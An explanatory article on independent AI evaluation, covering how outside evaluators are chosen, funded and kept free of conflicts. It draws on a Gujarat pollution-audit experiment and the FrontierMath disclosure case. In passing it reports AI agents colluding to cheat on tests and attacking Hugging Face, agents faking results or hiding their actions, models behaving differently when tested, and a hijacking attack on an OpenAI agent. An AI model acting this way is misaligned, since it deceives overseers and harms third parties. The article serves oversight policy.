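# Independent Third-Party AI Auditing: How Outside Evaluators Stay Credible When They Work with AI Companies

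## Outside evaluation of AI and how it can lose its independence

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, an organization that is neither a model's developer nor the developer's customer tests the model or examines how the developer manages its dangers. Most of this work concerns "frontier" AI, the general-purpose systems at or near the best that exist. The evaluators include nonprofits, consultancies, start-ups and government institutes. Few of them can compel a company to give them access, so they work by agreement. They depend on the company for the model and the documents, sometimes for money, and often for permission to publish. The public needs to be able to trust evaluators' favorable findings about a company, but the company usually decides which evaluators get access.

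### Why outsiders examine AI companies

Much of the evidence about whether an AI system is safe never becomes public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose 48 authors include employees of evaluation groups, argues that companies often have good reasons for this. A detailed description of a safeguard can help someone break it. Some models run only inside the company that built them, so nobody can test them from outside, and raw test results mean little without an expert to interpret them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave much the same explanation in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish material that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It would instead let outsiders see such material and have them publish evidence and reasoned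 conclusions.

The other reason is the company's interest in the result. A developer decides whether its own system is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model early. A close-knit team can also talk itself out of its doubts without anyone acting in bad faith. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led an evaluations team at Anthropic, said that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026).

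In July 2025, outside testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the session. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so it also shows a company choosing which outside findings to publicize.

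AI companies describe a more modest role for outside assessors. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists three functions: confirming the developer's results, testing its claims by different methods, and adding expertise or staff when the developer is short of them. The report treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement, with developers bringing assessors in when, and in as much depth as, they think will yield useful signals. However, a specialist who only fills a gap in the developer's staff does not provide an independent check on the developer. Two outsiders may run the same tests on a model when only one of them is in a position to contradict the company.

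### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks. It has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Apollo Research focuses on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of an unintended goal. Transluce, a research lab, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on the danger that models could help someone make a biological weapon.

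Two of the bodies, Goodfire and Faculty, are businesses. Goodfire sells interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal workings rather than its output. Its findings at OpenAI go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which led the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz to remark that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)). In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards.

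Governments have evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up a large testing team since November 2023 and describes its work in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the ChatGPT Agent flaws. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

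### How it began

In 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and the forerunner of METR. The team tested whether the model could seek power and act on its own. It saw several versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could process more text at once and solved problems better, and both abilities were relevant to the tests. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model. It wrote that ARC would have to experiment on the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risks reliably.

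By 2024 METR was a separate organisation, and it published a clarification because people believed it was the industry's auditor. It wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because the work had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies, and no company had formally committed to considering them before release. The companies had also supplied computing credits. METR was particularly worried that the public thought it officially oversaw every lab and would raise the alarm if something looked wrong. At the time, it seemed to METR that its work was limited more by the companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity.

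### Five different jobs

The confusion of 2024 arose because people used the word "audit" for several activities, which Brundage and colleagues distinguish by what the examiner does. Evaluating means measuring or characterising a property of a model or organisation, and verifying means confirming that a particular claim is true. Auditing means doing both against stated criteria, with access to non-public information, and reporting a conclusion.

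In internal testing, a company tests its own systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. About 1,200 of the agents worked together to cheat, which led to their attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

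Outside evaluation of models is the oldest kind of third-party work and includes ARC's tests of GPT-4. A recent example is Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July 2026, which looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved before release.

An audit of an organisation covers the company's behaviour as well as its model's capabilities. The closest example so far is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and METR assessed the risk that agents working inside the companies would pursue aims of their own. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against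 their users' intentions, some by faking results or hiding what they had done. METR called the exercise a pilot. It assessed one kind of risk in companies that had agreed to take part, which fell well short of checking a company's whole safety practice against a standard it could fail.

Reviewing a company's risk report is like refereeing a scientific paper. The company assesses how dangerous its own models are, and the outsider judges whether the argument holds. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report arguing that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how the model was being used. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably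 have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. This kind of review can catch a bad argument, but it starts from the questions the company chose to ask.

Embedded evaluation puts outside staff inside the company for weeks or months. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems close to that of its own risk assessors. The case for embedding is that testing a finished model is not enough. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the worst failures may happen during internal use, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Models may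 also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Apollo says no test of the final version could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

### One evaluation, from invitation to publication

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into that attack, is a useful example because reporters have reconstructed much of the process. The company had some way to influence the result at nearly every stage.

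OpenAI chose its own evaluators, and no regulator was involved in assigning them. It invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who came in as a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI plainly did not seek lenient evaluators, and a company in that much trouble may well have needed people whom sceptics would accept. Still, a company free to choose its evaluators can choose different ones next time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

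Paying an evaluator gives a company direct influence over it. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that depends on the company's fees risks losing income when it reports unwelcome findings. One that funds itself keeps its independence but may not be able to afford many staff.

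According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of access and limited the investigators to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone noticed. OpenAI's own 38-page report, released at the same time as METR's, covered the full two months in less depth. The public therefore has a detailed independent account of only one week and has to rely on OpenAI's account for the rest.

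The team also had only six days on site, two at first and the rest when OpenAI invited it back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) With so much material and so little time, the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team saw no specific case of the model lying to them but admitted it might not have noticed one. More time would have helped, but the team would probably still have needed AI to analyse this many transcripts.

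Before an evaluator publishes, the company usually reads the draft, and its rights at that stage vary widely by contract. An approval right, or sign-off, lets the company block publication until it agrees to the text. A redaction right lets it remove specified information but leaves the conclusions to the evaluator. Some evaluators also have a right to redaction disclosure, which lets them tell readers that material is missing and how that affects the conclusions. METR opened its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, but that Anthropic had become more open in the talks by the time it announced its METR agreement (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator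 METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

METR published its 91-page report on 26 August 2026, and in November OpenAI invited it back under one of four agreements for embedded assessments. This is evidence against the worry that one embarrassing report ends the relationship. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the new assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones found that in many of the four cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluating team and chooses which employees they may speak to. An evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, and readers cannot tell from its published report what it left out as a result.

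### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The heads of several AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, and the signatories wanted to settle what that should mean before the companies did. Some of them work for evaluators, Transluce, METR and SecureBio included, and would benefit from better terms. They asked for five things:

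1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Several viewpoints. Each company takes in more than one evaluating organisation, with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other and with its own employees.
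3. Transparency. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and contract terms, and can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and serves only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion by reasonable methods has some protection against lawsuits and can count on staying funded.
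5. Access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Evaluators get the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, along with candid one-on-one conversations. Data belonging to customers and other third parties stays off limits.

These conditions are a fair standard for judging the arrangements companies have since agreed to, but some are looser than they look. The independence condition rules out payment that depends on the findings but still allows the company under examination to pay the evaluator. The exception for intellectual property is even looser. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks, so a redaction the letter allows may still remove the most important evidence.

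The letter is not binding. Its signatories wanted such conditions standardised and enforced, and cited the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House later that month, which includes a pledge of independent auditors, is not binding either. The letter set no minimum length for an evaluation, though limited time was perhaps the most harmful restriction in the Hugging Face case. It also did not ask that someone other than the company choose the evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own.

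## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that hires its own evaluator can end up with a flattering report even when everybody involved is honest. The crudest way is audit shopping, in which the company looks for a lenient evaluator. Evaluators know that a reputation for leniency brings in work. Repeat business acts more slowly, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt on close calls. AI testing involves many close calls, such as how long to keep prompting a model before concluding that it cannot do something.

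A company can also get a favorable result by choosing among honest evaluators whose methods differ. One evaluator may spend weeks trying to get a model to show a dangerous ability, while another runs a standard set of tests once. Both report accurately, but the second will usually find less. The company may choose the second without intending any bias, because its method is also quicker and cheaper.

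The choice of evaluators also determines which questions outsiders answer. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, the four groups OpenAI signed in November 2026 are all examining how its models behave during training and internal use, and the safeguards around them. That is a sensible place to start after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI chose to leave out, for now, the danger that customers will misuse a released model.

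Research on finance suggests that it matters who pays. Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This fits a conflict of interest, but the agencies could also differ in other ways. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who cite this comparison in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), avoided that problem by changing the arrangement at random.

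### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

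The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and most were textile factories. By lot, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
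2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

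Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85% as within it, so roughly 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance. The pattern for airborne particles was especially suspicious, because a reading just under the limit would protect a client without attracting attention. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the rechecks found only 19% there.

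Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had placed them than at the plants that had hired them. This is probably the most important result for AI, because it means that the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

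About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely moved. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

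The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomized. The trial did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Two years may also be too short to see whether the recheckers would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

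### How random assignment removes the reward for leniency

An example with invented numbers shows how an evaluator's report could affect its income the following year. The evaluator earns $200,000 for each evaluation, so its expected income next year is that fee multiplied by its chance of getting the work. A company that chooses its own evaluator rehires a lenient one 90% of the time and a strict one 50% of the time. Under random assignment, an outside body draws one name a year from a pool of five. A third arrangement adds a second evaluator to random assignment, which repeats 20% of the evaluations and always notices leniency. A lenient evaluator that is caught loses its place in the pool.

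| Who gets the next contract | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator | Reward for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses | $100,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| Random draw from five | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Random draw, with rechecks | $40,000 | $32,000 | −$8,000 |

Choosing the evaluator by random draw removes the reward for lenient reports, because an evaluator's chance of being picked no longer depends on its past reports. It also stops the company from picking the most lenient of several honest evaluators whose methods differ, though the company may still draw that one by chance.

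The $8,000 penalty is small, however. If the company could also offer the evaluator consulting work with a profit of $20,000, leniency would be profitable again. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that in their own design, side payments could easily undo the effect of a generous fee if there were no rechecks, and that without random assignment, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Too low a fee would also undermine random assignment, because the evaluator would save money by skipping the tests. Letting evaluators stay in the pool for years makes the penalty larger.

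### What carries over to AI

The result for firms that worked under both systems applies best to AI evaluation, because it concerns incentives rather than chemistry. The same Gujarat auditors changed their reports when the way they were chosen and paid changed. This suggests that good people are not enough of a safeguard, even though many people in AI evaluation know and trust each other. Certification and a three-year limit on serving the same client were already in force when 29% of readings were false, so similar rules for AI evaluators would probably do little on their own.

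Rechecking could work in AI if the company kept the exact version of the model and gave a second evaluator the same access. But its value depends on agreement about what to measure. Two technicians who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, whereas two AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about how capable a model is or whether its behaviour was deceptive. A gap between their findings therefore does not show that either was lenient, which makes it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy. One possible substitute, from a theoretical paper by the economist Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention, is for the body in charge to secretly change something and see whether the examiner reports it. In AI, that could mean training a known flaw into a test model and checking which evaluators find it. This would measure skill at finding that kind of flaw, and perhaps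 not much else.

Random assignment is harder to copy for AI. The Gujarat trial had between 34 and 42 audit firms each year, all able to do much the same job. AI evaluators are few and specialised. SecureBio, whose expertise is in biological weapons, would be a poor substitute for Goodfire in analysing a model's internal workings. A lottery would have to run separately for each specialty, and some specialties may have only one or two capable groups. Evaluators also need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn the client's books, and suggested assigning auditors for more than one year.

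The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator. The law required the audit, and the regulator could close a plant that did not submit one. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Anthropic and OpenAI could refuse any evaluator they had not picked. Companies also have a legitimate reason to refuse, since a randomly chosen stranger would be handling model weights and trade secrets. A lottery among evaluators the companies had already cleared would address that concern, but it would give some of the choice back to the companies.

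### Who could withdraw the money

An evaluator's source of funding matters mainly because someone can cut off the money. The five arrangements now in use or under discussion differ a good deal in who can do that and why they might.

In the most familiar arrangement, the company pays the evaluator. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the examined party hired the auditor directly. Anthropic likewise pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It does so because of the "importance and urgency" of starting, but wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Separately from the price of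 the evaluation, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic itself described the arrangement as the wrong one in the long run. Anthropic's defence is that neither kind of outside funding exists yet, which is reasonable for the first few months but gets weaker with time. Nothing prevents one company from giving its evaluation budget to an independent body and letting that body choose the evaluator. Anthropic would then still pay the evaluator but no longer choose it, whereas in Gujarat paying and choosing went together.

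Anthropic could currently end the contract or let it lapse, perhaps over an unwelcome report, a delayed release or the cost. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. That reduces Accenture's dependence on Anthropic, but future clients will be watching how Accenture treats its first one. They might prefer a lenient evaluator, or they might want one whose approval people believe. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, even in Gujarat, that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

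In October Anthropic said that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a giant consultancy, could easily survive without Anthropic's fees, but it is less clear whether Faculty, the Accenture unit leading the work, could. Anthropic's test also does not cover an evaluator that could survive losing a client but would much rather keep it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and looked away from signs of fraud. Accenture, too, has other business with Anthropic, as a large customer and commercial partner.

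In a second group of arrangements, the company pays the evaluator no fee but supplies computing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out such terms for six weeks of work starting in early December 2026. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides the devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Tom's Guide reported that METR likewise evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

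Computing power that an evaluator uses to test a company's model on the company's own machines is closer to access than to income, because the evaluator could not use it for anything else. Free use of models for an evaluator's other work is more like a donation. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for its models or do less. METR discloses this, but readers could judge it better if they knew what the tokens were worth.

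An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still want to work with it again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. If OpenAI withdrew, Transluce's budget would not suffer, but it would lose the more important project. OpenAI will be deciding whether to go ahead at about the time it reads the pilot's findings. An unpaid evaluator therefore still has something to lose from a harsh report, though unlike a paid one, it can still pay its staff if the company says no.

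For METR, that ability comes mostly from donations. In August 2026 the organisation announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money is for studying what AI systems can do on their own, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems, and investigating incidents. METR's named supporters include the Audacious Project (a fund housed at TED, the conference organisation), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

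Donors can stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a change in a foundation's priorities or a shrinking fortune. When there are many donors, no single one has much power, which is an advantage over relying on one paying client. A donor with a financial stake in an AI company might still prefer gentle reports about it. The opposite pressure is at least as plausible, since people who fund a group that studies whether humans could lose control of AI presumably take that danger seriously and may be less keen to fund a long run of reports that all is well. Nobody has measured either effect on METR. Koivula and Tlaie object on more practical grounds that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of evaluators. METR's $71 million looks large for a nonprofit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend about $200 million a year.

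Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled industry fund instead. They suggest that each leading AI company contribute a fixed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, this is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money. The Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which an outside body, the Meridian Institute, initially ran, is a partial precedent.

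Under a pool like this, a company that disliked a report could not cut off the evaluator who wrote it. If membership was voluntary, though, the company could leave the pool, and several companies leaving together could end it. Companies might also press the fund's managers to avoid certain evaluators, and an industry association that provides the first money is well placed to do so. A legal duty to contribute would stop companies from withdrawing their money, and choosing evaluators by random draw would help protect the choice from pressure. Koivula and Tlaie propose neither a draw nor rechecks. The Gujarat trial supports their plan less directly than it seems to, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the factories did not pay into it. Compulsory contributions from the factories would probably have worked as well, but the trial did not test that.

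The remaining source is public money. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on assessing loss of control. A minister, a legislature or an agency could withdraw such funding. A new government may have other priorities, or officials who are courting an AI company's investment may not welcome a damaging report about it. Public funders have the advantage over AI companies of having no model to sell. But an evaluator funded entirely by government grants would still need a company's permission to evaluate it, unless the government also had the power to require access.

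Anthropic now has two of these arrangements. It pays Accenture but does not fund the work of METR's embedded staff. If the two ever examine the same question, their reports will be worth comparing, though the comparison will be much weaker evidence than the one in Gujarat because METR and Accenture differ in far more than who pays them.

### Who approves the evaluator's staff

Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI must also review and approve the individual Transluce staff members before they start. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

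The security and confidentiality concerns are reasonable, because these people will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the raw reasoning of other models. Any company would check outsiders before giving them that access. Screening for conflicts of interest is different because the company being examined is judging whether its examiner is biased. A researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI, or who used to work there and left unhappily, could look like a conflict to OpenAI but a useful sceptic to everyone else.

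Neither side has reported a refusal, but the power to refuse people could shape the team even if it is never used. Like any organisation with a deadline and a six-week window, Transluce has an incentive to put forward people who will be accepted. This is audit shopping at the level of individuals, except that the evaluator does some of the selecting. In Gujarat, by contrast, the state regulator set the qualifications for audit teams, and the factories had no say over who was on the team assigned to them.

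Transluce has some protection. It can take disagreements over the conditions of the pilot to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. It will also document the conditions it worked under. Publishing how many people OpenAI turned down, and on which of the three grounds, would help further. Having someone other than OpenAI do the vetting would be better still, because OpenAI could not then use a security check to choose its examiners.

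## Conflicts of interest and their disclosure

To screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, OpenAI has to decide what counts as one. Under a typical definition, from MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), a conflict is any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement and objectivity. Plenty of people with conflicts do honest work, so pointing out a conflict is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The rules deal with share ownership because outsiders can often find out whether an evaluator owns shares in a company, but rarely whether the shares affected the report.

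AI evaluation has no uniform rules of this kind, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out. Evaluators have their own policies, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry for the public to regard them as independent. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) then found several loopholes in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

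### The ties that matter

| Tie to the company | How it could sway a report | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | A harsh report may lower their value | The owner, by selling |
| A past job | Loyalty, or a grudge | Nobody, though it may fade |
| A job offer, or talks about one | The company can decide after reading the report | The evaluator, by ending the talks |
| Consulting | Hope of more work | The consultant, by declining more work |
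| Other business between the two organisations | A harsh report may cost a larger contract | Either organisation, at a price |
| Donors who own shares | The evaluator may not want to upset them | The donor, by selling, or the evaluator, by refusing the gift |
| Family or friends who work there | A harsh report may hurt them | Nobody, though the evaluator can step aside |

People who leave an AI company may keep their shares for years. An evaluator who still holds $2 million of them would lose $100,000 if their report lowered the share price by 5%. Most reports will not move the price, but the author cannot be sure of that beforehand. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should eventually make its shares easier to sell, which weakens one excuse for keeping them. The listing also means that people with ordinary pension savings may come to own a small part of the company through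 index funds, so a ban on all holdings would exclude almost everyone. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, draws a reasonable line in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Its staff may not own individual stocks in companies they cover, or AI-related funds, but they may own broader index funds.

An evaluator's past job at the company is harder to judge as a conflict of interest than the prospect of a future one. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or may have left in anger, but either way knows better than most outsiders where to look for problems. The prospect of a future job is a more serious conflict because the company can read the report before deciding whether to hire the evaluator.

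Evaluators disagree about whether to charge AI companies for consulting. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges the frontier AI companies it works with because, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*, working for free would subsidise private businesses. Any revenue goes to its charitable mission, and it says it has strict independence safeguards. METR takes no payment from AI companies. FAR.AI has a point that free expert work is a gift to the company, but an evaluator that charges a fee can lose income as well as access if the company stops working with it.

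An evaluator may not know about some of their employer's ties to an AI developer. A researcher testing a model in good faith may be unaware that the employer's largest donor owns shares in the model's developer, or that another department is negotiating a contract with that company. Asking staff to declare their own interests will not reveal such ties, so the organisation has to look for them itself.

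### How secrecy damaged FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. The best models of the time could solve about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. On the same day Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

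Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch accepted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though not to a set that Epoch was keeping back as a check. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

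Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but most people who read about the 25% score it announced in December did not know that the company had paid for the test and could see many of the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap had innocent explanations, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch's set of problems had changed. Those explanations would have been easier to accept if Epoch had disclosed the funding from the start.

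Epoch had already signed away its right to disclose its conflict of interest when the conflict became embarrassing. Epoch was building a test rather than inspecting a company, but embedded evaluators could make the same mistake. If they wait until publication to consider disclosure, they may find that their contracts forbid it. Evaluators therefore need to secure the right to disclose who is paying them, and for what, before they start work.

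### Four remedies and their limits

Disclosure means telling readers about the tie and letting them decide how much it matters. It is easy to do and does not require anyone to leave the project, but readers rarely know how far to discount a report. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher, and they exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and they did worse than volunteers whose advisers had not disclosed it. The effect may well be weaker for AI evaluators, who have reputations to protect and expect journalists and rival researchers to read their disclosures. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

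Recusal removes a person with a conflict from the work. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, excludes assessors from any application where they have a known conflict, such as owning shares in a company the application names, under its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists*. Bak-Coleman describes a milder version used by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

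Recusal is harder to apply to an AI evaluation than to a vote, because a biased evaluator can influence the result through the choice of tests, the effort put into making a model misbehave, or the wording of the summary. A workable recusal rule would let a former employee of the company explain how its systems fit together but keep that person away from the conclusions. Recusal doesn't help when the evaluating organisation itself has the conflict, because nobody is left to do the work.

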